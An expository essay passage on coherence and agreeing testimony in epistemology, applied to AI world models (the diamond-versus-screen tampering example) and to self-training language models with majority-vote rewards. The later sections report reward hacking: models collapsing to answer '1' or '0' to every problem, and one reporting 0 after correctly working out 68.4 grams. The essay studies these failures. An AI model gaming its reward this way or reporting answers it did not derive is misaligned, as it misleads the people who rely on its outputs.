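Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that greater coherence does not always mean a higher probability of truth. If we hear that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly, learning that Tweety is a penguin makes the story more coherent. But the three claims together can't be more probable than the first two alone. This objection leaves out the evidence for the claims. The relevant probability is that of the claims *given the reports*, and Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that three claims backed by three reports can be more probable than two of them backed by two reports.

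A fairer test compares sets of claims that come from independent, partly reliable witnesses, and holds the reliability fixed. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure passes even this test. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a version with numbers. They measure reliability on a scale from 0, for a worthless witness, to 1, for one who never reports a falsehood. Their two sets each contain three claims and have the same 5% chance, before anyone reports, of being entirely true. The sets differ in how the other 95% is spread:

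| | One claim false | Two claims false | All three false | Probability that all are true, reliability 0.9 | Probability that all are true, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Very reliable witnesses rarely make two mistakes together, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in the first set. Mediocre witnesses make two mistakes often enough that the 0.70 in the second set counts heavily against it. A measure that ranks the first set as more coherent therefore gives the wrong order at reliability 0.9, while one that ranks the second set higher is wrong at 0.5. Ranking them equally is also wrong, because their probabilities differ.

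Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proved a similar theorem with only two witnesses, who make the same claim. Each witness is perfectly reliable with probability $q$ and otherwise is only guessing, and nobody knows which. If the claim had probability $h$ at the start, then after both reports its probability is

$$\frac{\left(h + q(1-h)\right)^2}{h + q^2(1-h)}.$$

Suppose two sources independently report the same claim. Each is reliable with probability $q$ and otherwise guesses, naming the claim with a chance equal to its prior probability. If $q$ is 0.5, their agreement raises a claim with a prior of 0.1 to 0.93, but a claim with a prior of 0.5 only to 0.90, because two guessers would rarely both name the unlikely claim. If $q$ is 0.1, the order reverses, and the claims reach 0.33 and 0.60. So whichever of the two agreements a measure ranks as more coherent, some value of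 $q$ makes it less probable than the other.

This proof does not apply to the overlap measure, because that measure gives every perfect agreement a score of 1. Olsson had already found a different problem with it. Suppose ninety-nine of a hundred onlookers say that a die came up one, and the last says it came up one or two. Their reports get a lower overlap score than those of two onlookers who both say "one", although the hundred reports are much better evidence.

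The theorems rule out any score, calculated only from the probabilities of the claims, that *always* ranks the more probable set first when the witnesses are independent, credible and equally reliable. Agreement is still useful, since another independent and credible witness against Smith always makes his guilt more probable. Olsson (2018) reports in *Bayesian Epistemology* that Staffan Angere found, using computer simulations, that on almost all the established measures a more coherent set is usually also more probable. That makes coherence a decent rule of thumb, though we can't tell from the score which cases are the exceptions.

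Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption in their own proof is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. Huemer objects to a different assumption, that coherence depends only on the reports' contents. If one witness says the same thing twice, the contents are the same as when two witnesses agree, but only a second witness gives us extra evidence. Huemer would also hold fixed the starting probability of each separate claim, but then the proofs no longer work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply risks making coherence a guide to truth by definition, if we hold enough things fixed.

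### Can worthless reports add up after all?

Huemer also turned against his own theorem of 1997. Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, argued that coherentists can reject its assumptions, and he later explained his revised view in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* on Fake Nous, his blog. The point of conditional independence was to exclude witnesses who copy, he says, and a weaker condition does that. Once the first witness has named Smith, the second need only be likelier to do so if Smith is guilty than if he is innocent:

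$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) > P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A)$$

With this condition, two reports that are worthless singly can together raise the probability of $A$. But if *neither* witness names Smith, that also counts as evidence of his guilt. To avoid this, Huemer redefines a report as having no credibility of its own if it leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged when the other witness fails to back it up, so that $P(A \mid E_1, \neg E_2) = P(A)$.

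These conditions are consistent, but they give each report some credibility in the original sense. Suppose that one report without the other leaves the probability of Smith at 0.10 and that both together raise it to 0.25. Someone who has heard only the first witness doesn't yet know which case she is in, so her probability should lie between the two figures. The first report alone therefore raises it above 0.10.

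Poston replaces probabilities with Thagard's theory, in which the claims to accept are those that satisfy the most constraints. For a single witness of unknown reliability, the hypotheses that she is truthful and that she is misleading satisfy two constraints each. With two witnesses there is more to explain, namely that they agree and that nobody has observed any contact between them. The hypothesis that both are truthful and independent now wins, as BonJour would have expected, but only by twelve constraints to eleven. The hypothesis that both are misleading and in collusion falls one short because it does not explain the lack of observed contact. Without that evidence the two hypotheses would tie, so Poston's model also depends on having a reason to think that the witnesses have not coordinated.

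He thinks the probabilistic proofs go wrong by fixing each witness's credibility in advance, when surprising agreement ought to change our opinion of it. But a probabilistic model can allow for this, and the one in Olsson's 2005 proof does. Suppose each witness is as likely to be reliable as to be guessing, and the claim's initial probability is 0.1. After one report, the chance that the witness is reliable is still 0.5. After a second report that agrees, it rises to 0.85. However, the first report alone has already raised the claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.55. A real chance that a witness is telling the truth gives her some credibility, unless the chance that she is lying cancels it.

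Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, finds another gap in the proofs, which do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details.

BonJour claimed that agreement would support even the reports of habitual liars, which are "much more likely to be false than true". Roche takes him to mean that a report lacks credibility if its content is no more than 50% likely given the report, not if the report makes no difference to that likelihood. On this reading, BonJour is often right. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness lies four times out of five, picking one of the nine false names at random. One witness naming Smith raises the probability of his guilt only from 0.10 to 0.20, so the report is still probably a lie. But each witness is more likely to give the true name than any particular false one, so if ten such witnesses independently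 name Smith, he is more than 99% likely to be guilty. With only two suspects, every lie names the same innocent person, so agreement among the same liars counts against what they say.

Roche argues that coherentists can accept individual credibility in this statistical sense. He borrows BonJour's example of Norman, who is a reliable clairvoyant without knowing it and finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Norman's belief makes it much more probable that the President is there, but a coherentist would call the belief unjustified because Norman has no reason to hold it. This kind of credibility is a matter of how beliefs are connected to the world, which the believer may know nothing about. Roche's argument is a good defence of coherentism's consistency, but coherence still depends just as much on that connection.

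### Obeying the probability axioms is a different property

So far, coherence has meant agreement or mutual support. Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities, also call someone's probabilities coherent if they obey the axioms of probability theory. Beliefs can be coherent in this second sense without supporting each other. For example, the usual probabilities for two tosses of a fair coin obey the axioms, but a belief about one toss gives no support to a belief about the other.

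The best-known argument for obeying the axioms concerns betting. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 should think 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If she also gives a probability of 0.7 to no rain, she will pay $1.40 for a pair of tickets, only one of which pays out, and lose 40 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against a person whose probabilities obey the axioms.

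Protection from a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, has little to do with accuracy. A forecaster in a desert where it rains one day in a hundred could give rain a probability of 0.99 every day and no rain 0.01, which obeys the probability axioms. If she pays 99 cents each day for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, then over a hundred days she spends $99 and collects $1. Her $98 loss isn't the result of a Dutch book, because she would have made $1 if it had rained every day. Her colleague gives rain 0.02 and no rain 0.99, which is far closer to the truth. But his probabilities add up to 1.01, so a bookmaker can sell him both tickets and take a cent a day from him whatever the weather. Over the same hundred days he loses $1.

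Her beliefs could also support each other and still be false. She could expect clouds, wet roads and full wells too, and each expectation would make the others more reasonable.

### Two conditions for useful agreement

The first condition is that each source is individually credible, meaning it is at least somewhat more likely to report a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. The second is that the sources do not share their errors, so if the claim is false, one source's mistake should not make the next source much more likely to repeat it. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet relied on both conditions in his jury theorem. As Olsson describes it, if voters are independent and somewhat reliable, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

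Nobody can check either condition just by reading the reports. Ten statements that Smith did it look the same whether they come from ten observers, ten coin tosses or one rumour, and the same is true of ten answers sampled from one AI model. To tell these apart, we need cases where we already know the truth, so we can see how often each source is right and whether the sources tend to go wrong together.

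## Can two models predict the same sensor readings and describe different worlds?

Suppose the vault's owners record every day whether the camera shows a diamond or an empty pedestal, and whether a guard who goes in to look reports the diamond present or missing. The diamond is away for cleaning one day in ten, and the guard misreports one day in a hundred. At least two models fit this record.

The diamond model has a latent state for whether the diamond is on the pedestal. That state determines what the camera shows and, apart from the guard's mistakes, what he reports. The image model has a latent state for whether the camera's image contains a diamond, and no state for the diamond itself. In the image model the guard's report depends on the image, as if he had looked at a monitor instead of the pedestal. While the camera works normally, both models give each kind of day the same probability:

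| Camera shows | Guard reports | Diamond model | Image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Present | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Diamond | Missing | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Empty pedestal | Missing | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Empty pedestal | Present | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Someone comparing the models starts with prior odds, which express how plausible each seemed before any data came in. Each day's record multiplies those odds by the ratio of its probability under one model to its probability under the other. Because the two models predict the same readings, that ratio is always 1, and odds that start at 3 to 1 are still 3 to 1 after ten million days.

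The data rule out many models. One that expected the diamond to be away every other day would fall behind both of these by a factor of about $10^{16}$ in a hundred days. But predictive fit can't distinguish these two from each other, so the alternative systems objection to coherentism has a counterpart even for models constrained by real evidence.

Now suppose the vault drops the diamond down a chute and puts up a screen with a picture of it. Both models can predict that the camera will show a diamond. But the diamond model gives a probability of 0.99 that the guard will go in and report "missing", while the image model gives 0.01. A single visit can therefore shift the odds between the models by a factor of 99. If nobody goes in, the odds don't change, even though the tampering has happened.

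Until then, the choice between the two models depends entirely on the prior. A neural network's closest equivalent to a prior is its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

### Relabelling the latent states

The image model leaves the diamond out. Two models can also contain exactly the same information and still carve up a situation differently.

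Suppose a model draws a latent state $z$ from a distribution $p$ and produces the observation $x = g(z)$. Take any reversible relabelling $f$ that leaves the distribution $p$ unchanged, and define

$$z' = f(z), \qquad g'(z') = g(f^{-1}(z')).$$

Then $g'(z') = g(z)$, so the relabelled model produces the same observations with the same probabilities. If the model also predicts how states change, relabelling its transition rule in the same way leaves the probability of every sequence of observations unchanged.

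For example, let $z_1$ be how far the diamond sits from the centre of the pedestal and $z_2$ the brightness of the lamp. Suppose the two are independent and each is measured on a scale that gives it a standard bell curve. The mixtures $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and follow the same curve, so a model could use either pair. A developer who took the first mixture for the diamond's position would wrongly think the diamond had moved whenever somebody turned up the lamp.

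Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that observations that depend nonlinearly on hidden variables do not generally determine those variables. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this result for methods that try to give each independent factor in the data its own latent variable. With two or more factors, infinitely many models produce the same distribution of observations while mixing the factors, so a method that separates the factors of one such model must mix those of another. Unlimited data would not help. However, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem covers arbitrary data sets and ignores structure that real ones may have.

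Later work recovers the latent variables by assuming some of that structure. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method that trains latent states to be predictable from one another while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. The paper proves that the method recovers the true latent variables, up to a linear transformation, when those variables change over time by a fixed rule with added noise. Within that class of worlds, the guarantee holds only if the true latent variables are Gaussian.

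Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add actions. Their theorem recovers both the latent state and the effect of each action, given these assumptions:

- The dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise, and their statistics do not change over time.
- Training reaches the exact minimum of the prediction error, with unlimited data.
- No part of the state is too unpredictable compared with the rest. If the most predictable direction has 90% of its variance predictable one step ahead, the least predictable must have more than 81%.
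- The actions vary even when the state is the same.
- Each observation corresponds to exactly one state.

Even then, the recovery is only up to a rotation or reflection, so it does not rule out the mixture of diamond and lamp, which is a reflection. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) gives further conditions under which the effects of actions determine the individual components.

The last assumption on the list is the hardest to satisfy in the vault, because a diamond on the pedestal and a good picture of one on a screen are different states that give the same observation. The theorem therefore does not cover the case the vault's owners worry about most.

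### Beliefs that no action ever tests

Zhang and colleagues' assumption about varied actions also matters. Suppose the vault is $z$ degrees too warm and the AI always responds with $z$ units of cooling, $a = z$. One model predicts that tomorrow's excess will be $1.2z - 0.3a$, so the vault would keep getting hotter without cooling. Another predicts $0.9z$ regardless of the cooling. As long as $a = z$, both predict $0.9z$. If the first model is true and the AI trusts the second, it may switch the cooling off to save power, and an excess of 10 degrees will grow to 12 and then 14.4.

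Adding a little random variation to the actions solves the problem in principle, but in practice the problem remains severe. Zhang and colleagues show that if the random part has a standard deviation of 0.1, a model's error on freely varied actions can be a hundred times its error on the usual ones. In their experiments without random variation, models predicted the results of the usual actions accurately and those of other actions badly.

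Mistakes of this kind can persist in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993). Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in the game. The players' beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently can be false. Because they don't act differently, they never see evidence that those beliefs are wrong.

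For example, the vault's AI can leave the lights on overnight for \$10. It predicts a 20% chance that a burglar will come on a dark night and do \$1,000 of damage, so it expects a dark night to cost \$200. In fact, the burglar would never come in the dark, because he couldn't work. He also stays away when the lights are on, because the guard would see him. The AI keeps the lights on every night, correctly predicts that no burglar will come, and spends \$3,650 a year to prevent burglaries that would never happen. Twenty dark nights without a burglary would multiply the odds favouring the true model over the AI's by about 87, but the AI never turns the lights off.

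If the AI instead believed dark nights were safe when they were dangerous, it would turn off the lights and discover its mistake. Errors that make an action look worse than it is therefore tend to outlast errors that make it look better. But an AI that wrongly believed dark nights were dangerous might still risk a few to test that belief, if it planned years ahead and allowed for being wrong.

The AI could also work out the answer without experimenting. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict untried responses. An AI that knew the burglar needed light could infer that he would stay at home. It is harder to determine when false beliefs make no difference to the outcome. Fudenberg and Levine had stated conditions under which players reach the same outcome as they would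 with correct beliefs about one another, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample.

### What is such a model about?

Whether the image model is wrong when its latent state still corresponds to "diamond" after the screen goes up depends on what that state represents.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had always been in a vat, fed signals by a computer, could not think about trees. Nothing in its history connects its word "tree" to real trees. At most, the word refers to whatever in the computer produces its tree experiences, so the brain may be right when it thinks there is a tree in front of it. In "The Matrix as Metaphysics", David Chalmers similarly argued that someone who had always lived in a simulation would have mostly true beliefs about her hands and furniture. If she was mistaken, it would be about what these things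 are ultimately made of.

On this approach the image model is right, because the camera's image does contain a diamond. But the owners want to know about the diamond itself, and they will take a true statement about the image to be about the pedestal, where it is false. More footage won't fix this, and neither will a more honest reporter, because the model contains nothing further to report.

There may be no settled answer to whether a latent state represents the diamond or its image. Throughout training, the two were always present or absent together, so the state's causal history fits either. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that claims about what networks represent need a stronger criterion for determining what a representation is about, and suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks. That would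 help with the vault only if success at some task depended on the difference between a diamond and its picture.

This charitable reading also has a limit. Chalmers accepted that someone who had only recently entered a simulation would have many false beliefs about her present surroundings, because her concepts came from the world outside. A model that learned its diamond state from real diamonds, and then failed to detect the screen, would be in the same position, and its picture would be false.

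### Does competence force a model to be accurate?

A natural reply is that the image model will eventually cause a failure, so an AI that succeeds at enough different tasks must have a better model. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind support versions of this reply.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision and receives a score. Before the agent decides, someone may intervene on the environment, for instance by moving an object or fixing a variable at some value, and the agent knows about the change. If the agent's choices stay close to the best possible under every such intervention, those choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The proof varies the mixture of interventions and finds the points at which the agent's best choice switches. These points determine which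 variables affect which others, and how strongly. The error in the reconstructed model shrinks to zero as the agent approaches perfect performance.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision leaves the environment unchanged, as a doctor's diagnosis does. This excludes a vault that puts up its own screen, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. The theorem also assumes that the best choice depends on the state of the environment, and the proof fails for a few finely balanced environments in which a variable has no effect on the expected score. It covers only variables that influence the score, so if real diamonds and perfect fakes receive the same score, an agent can perform perfectly without representing the difference.

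The required interventions include putting up a screen. An agent with only the image model would then mispredict the guard, so it would not meet the theorem's condition. The theorem therefore rules out the image model only for agents that already cope with tampering.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces interventions with goals. The agent can affect its environment and pursues sequences of up to $n$ subgoals. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. For every goal, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best achievable.

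The proof treats the agent's choices as answers to a questionnaire. Imagine a lever that opens a door with an unknown probability $p$. We offer the agent a choice between two goals: press a red button and then see the door open at most $k$ times in the next 100 pulls, or press a blue button and then see it open more than $k$ times. A competent agent presses blue when $k$ is low and red when $k$ is high, and switches somewhere near $100p$. Repeating this for each action and state recovers an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

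$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which exceeds the probability itself, so an agent this capable could behave as if the event never happened. This is a serious gap because tampering is likely to be rare.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need to learn any transition probabilities. But their method for recovering a model from an agent can work even when its assumptions don't hold. In a random environment with 20 states, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was accurate on average.

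The assumption that matters most for the vault is that the agent sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows agents to act at random if $\delta$ is below one half. The result applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because Cifuentes defines the goals by the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

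Developers who score the vault on its footage have set a goal about observations. The theorems would apply if the developers could score it on what happens to the diamond, but to do that they would already need a way to check on the diamond.

A similar problem arises when an agent is only partly competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where the agent's performance guarantee fails, one can construct a different world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. We therefore can't tell which of the two worlds the behaviour reflects by watching the agent.

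### What trained models have learned

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. They then trained it further on a small sample of gravitational forces to test whether it would generalise according to Newton's law. When they fitted formulas to its force predictions in five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One depended only on a mass, with no term for distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

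Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello are closer to the vault example. Models trained on lists of moves predicted mostly legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often placed pieces wrongly, but the legal moves on its mistaken board often matched those on the real one. They conclude that such a model recovers "enough of" the board to work out which moves can come next. Similarly, a video predictor might recover enough of the vault to predict the next frame.

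*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with the planets to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Their transformers fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When Liu and colleagues also restricted the network to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces.

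This is good evidence that transformers can learn the deeper law. It also illustrates the problem of equal fit. Ellipses and forces both predict an undisturbed orbit, and which one the network learned depended on a design choice by Liu and colleagues, who knew which answer they wanted. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises a different concern about such tests, that adapting a model to examine it can corrupt the physics it has learned. If so, the extra training in Vafa and colleagues' experiments may have made their model look worse than it was.

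In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three kinds of world model on simple control tasks, such as moving a cart to swing a pole upright. They ran each model forward on a recorded series of actions and compared its predicted latent states with those it inferred from the actual observations. For a system called TD-MPC2, agreement after ten steps on the cart task was 97.4% when it received the true physical state and 29.6% when it received camera images. TD-MPC2 could still swing the pole up from images because its components trained on reward made up for the inaccurate world model. When the researchers removed those components and planned with the world model alone, performance dropped sharply.

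Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, not as evidence about all world models. The results show that success at one task is weak evidence of an accurate model. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which concerns agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. Scale may not be enough to ensure an accurate model either. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five architectures in 25 physical regimes and found that larger models and more pretraining improved some results but did not reliably make the models robust to unfamiliar conditions.

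### Do different models converge on the same picture?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. If equally good models did tend towards one model of reality, the many other models that fit the same data might not matter in practice.

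Whether models appear to converge depends on how one measures similarity. Gröger and colleagues corrected for the fact that larger models can score as more similar by chance in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards global similarity then largely disappeared. Agreement between models still increased with size on which items are nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction may have removed the global trend, so whether models converge globally remains open.

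*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the representations converge to. Most of this work compares representations of images and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes its extension to models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored.

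Agreement between models, like agreement between witnesses, is weak evidence if they make the same errors. Models trained on similar data are likely to share the gaps in that data. Ten laboratories that trained on the same untampered footage could all end up with the image model.

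## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Developers can also make agreement a goal of training by rewarding a language model for giving the answer it gives most often. To train a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, they normally compare its answers with reference answers and make the correct solutions more likely. Reference answers are expensive, and they may not exist for problems that experts can't solve. Measuring a model's agreement with itself requires no reference answers, only computing time.

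### The majority-vote reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, repeat four steps:

1. Take a small batch of problems, usually 16, and have the model write 32 solutions to each.
2. For each problem, find the most common final answer.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that rewarded solutions become more likely.

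The adjusted model then answers the next batch, so the model that supplies the labels is also the one being trained.

Rewarding agreement can help if the most common answer is right more often than a single sample. On mathematics benchmarks it usually is, because the wrong answers differ from one another. But samples from one model can easily share errors, unlike the independent witnesses against Smith. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Taking a vote raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. If a model is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote is nearly always wrong. Even among the questions with the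 most agreement, the majority was right only 52.5% of the time for the first model and 28.6% for the second.

That experiment involved no training. To see what training adds, it is easiest to use a smoother reward that Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse. An answer's reward is the probability that another sample from the model would agree with it. Its advantage is how far this reward exceeds the average:

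$$A_i = p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$$

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.4 and another wrong answer with probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. In the simplest version of the update, training adds each advantage to the logarithm of that answer's probability and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

| Answer | Start | First advantage | After 1 update | After 5 updates | After 10 updates |
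|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.50 | +0.08 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.997 |
| Right | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| Also wrong | 0.10 | −0.32 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The right answer's probability falls from the first update, although it started at 40%. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right, so if the answer that started at 50% had been correct, the same ten updates would have made the model almost perfect on this problem.

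Developers have tried rewarding a model's confidence, low entropy (little spread in its predictions) and several kinds of voting. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that all of these rewards, which come from the model alone, sharpen the preferences it started with. This helps when the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and does damage otherwise.

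### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model specialised for mathematics. They trained it separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original, whichever set it had trained on. With two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

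On the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, the self-trained model at first improved about as fast as one trained on true answers. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then fell steeply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward jumped towards its maximum. By step 1,200 the model was responding to problems with a few incoherent fragments of text followed by the answer 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it answered 1 instead of 8.

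Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to everything is an optimal solution to the problem they set, because a model that does this always agrees with itself. They call the result reward hacking.

A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family also collapsed on DAPO, and the first model collapsed on one of the easier sets when training continued past two passes through the data. Every self-generated reward that He and colleagues tried produced the same rise and fall. The timing of the fall depended more on the model's initial abilities than on the engineering.

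Agreement can also rise without much gain in accuracy, even when a model doesn't collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly on the 2024 problems from a mathematics competition. Its accuracy on them rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with majority voting and to 62.7% with true answers, but the share of samples that agreed with the majority rose much faster under voting.

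In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B, on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it was asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. In its written reasoning, it correctly calculated 0.2 moles at 342 grams per mole, or 68.4 grams, but it gave its final answer as 0. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Every sample ended in 0, so 0 was the majority answer and both solutions earned full reward.

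It is hard to see how the model could have reached 68.4 without doing the chemistry, although written reasoning doesn't directly show a model's latent state. The model understood the problem well enough, but the objective rewarded agreement instead of correctness, and the model reported a different answer from the one it had worked out. More training in chemistry wouldn't fix that. The worked example is different because training almost eliminates the right answer, so the model may have nothing better left to report.

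Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model could score well under majority voting by answering 0 to every problem. Their alternative also rewards solutions whose intermediate steps already make the final answer likely, as measured by the model's own probabilities. This helps on ordinary problems, where wrong solutions tend to shift between answers, and their models performed almost as well as ones trained on true answers. But a model that gave 0 a high probability from the first line onwards would still count as perfectly consistent, which may be why they also added a bonus for exploring less predictable steps.

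### Exploration and the first majority

An obvious remedy for a model that settles on one answer is to push it to keep trying others. Researchers call this exploration. Hwang and Hwang study how much of it is needed, starting with a single problem that has $n$ possible answers. In their simplest model, the agreement reward pulls the probabilities towards one answer while exploration pulls them towards equality with strength $c$. There are three regimes:

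- If $c$ is below $1/n$, only collapsed outcomes are stable, and the answer that was most common at the start almost always wins.
- If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, the model always ends up giving every answer equally often.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

With three answers, the boundaries are 0.333 and 0.375. In the worked example, exploration of strength 0.2 would leave the leading wrong answer at about 0.84, and the right answer and the other wrong answer at about 0.08 each. With a strength of 0.4, all three would end at one third, and no strength would put the right answer ahead.

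Hwang and Hwang prove that if a wrong answer starts out more probable than the right one, the right answer can never overtake it under any exploration that treats all answers alike. To overtake it, the right answer would first have to become equally probable. But when two answers are equally probable, a training rule that treats them alike changes both by the same amount, so they stay equal. The same reasoning works backwards in time, so they must always have been equal. Two answers that start with different probabilities can therefore get closer but never change places. A correction has to come from something that treats right and wrong answers differently, such as a verifier.

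The next experiment tested exploration on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without exploration, 66% to 79% of the problems that had been open at the start ended with at least 95% of the samples giving one answer. A bonus for rare answers cut this share to under 2%. It also raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct from 56% to 71%. But a single sample was correct only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training.

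Keeping the right answer among the samples is useful only if something can pick it out. On this deliberately difficult selection of problems, a separate model trained to judge solutions chose among 32 samples. Accuracy fell from 60.3% for the original model to 52.6% after training without the bonus and 56.9% after training with it, so the bonus prevented only part of the loss.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

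Majority voting sometimes comes close to training on true answers, which would be surprising if each problem were separate. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the problems are linked because one set of parameters answers all of them. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest comes from the other problems in the batch.

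A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as other wrong labels. Suppose a batch contains 256 wrong labels, each giving a push of equal size. Their combined push is 256 times as large as a single one if they all share a direction, but only about 16 times as large if their directions are unrelated, because most of the pushes then cancel. Correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh wrong labels that push in unrelated directions.

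Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the update that the same solutions would produce under different rewards. They compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On five models, the expected update from majority voting had a cosine of 1 with the update from true answers, within the margin of error. They also took true labels for one of the models and deliberately corrupted some, either at random or by a rule based on the length of the solution:

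| Share of labels corrupted | Cosine, corrupted at random | Cosine, corrupted by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are sampling error. Random corruption slows learning without changing its direction, but the same amount of corruption can reverse that direction if it follows a shared rule. The same problem has long been known with witnesses who share their errors.

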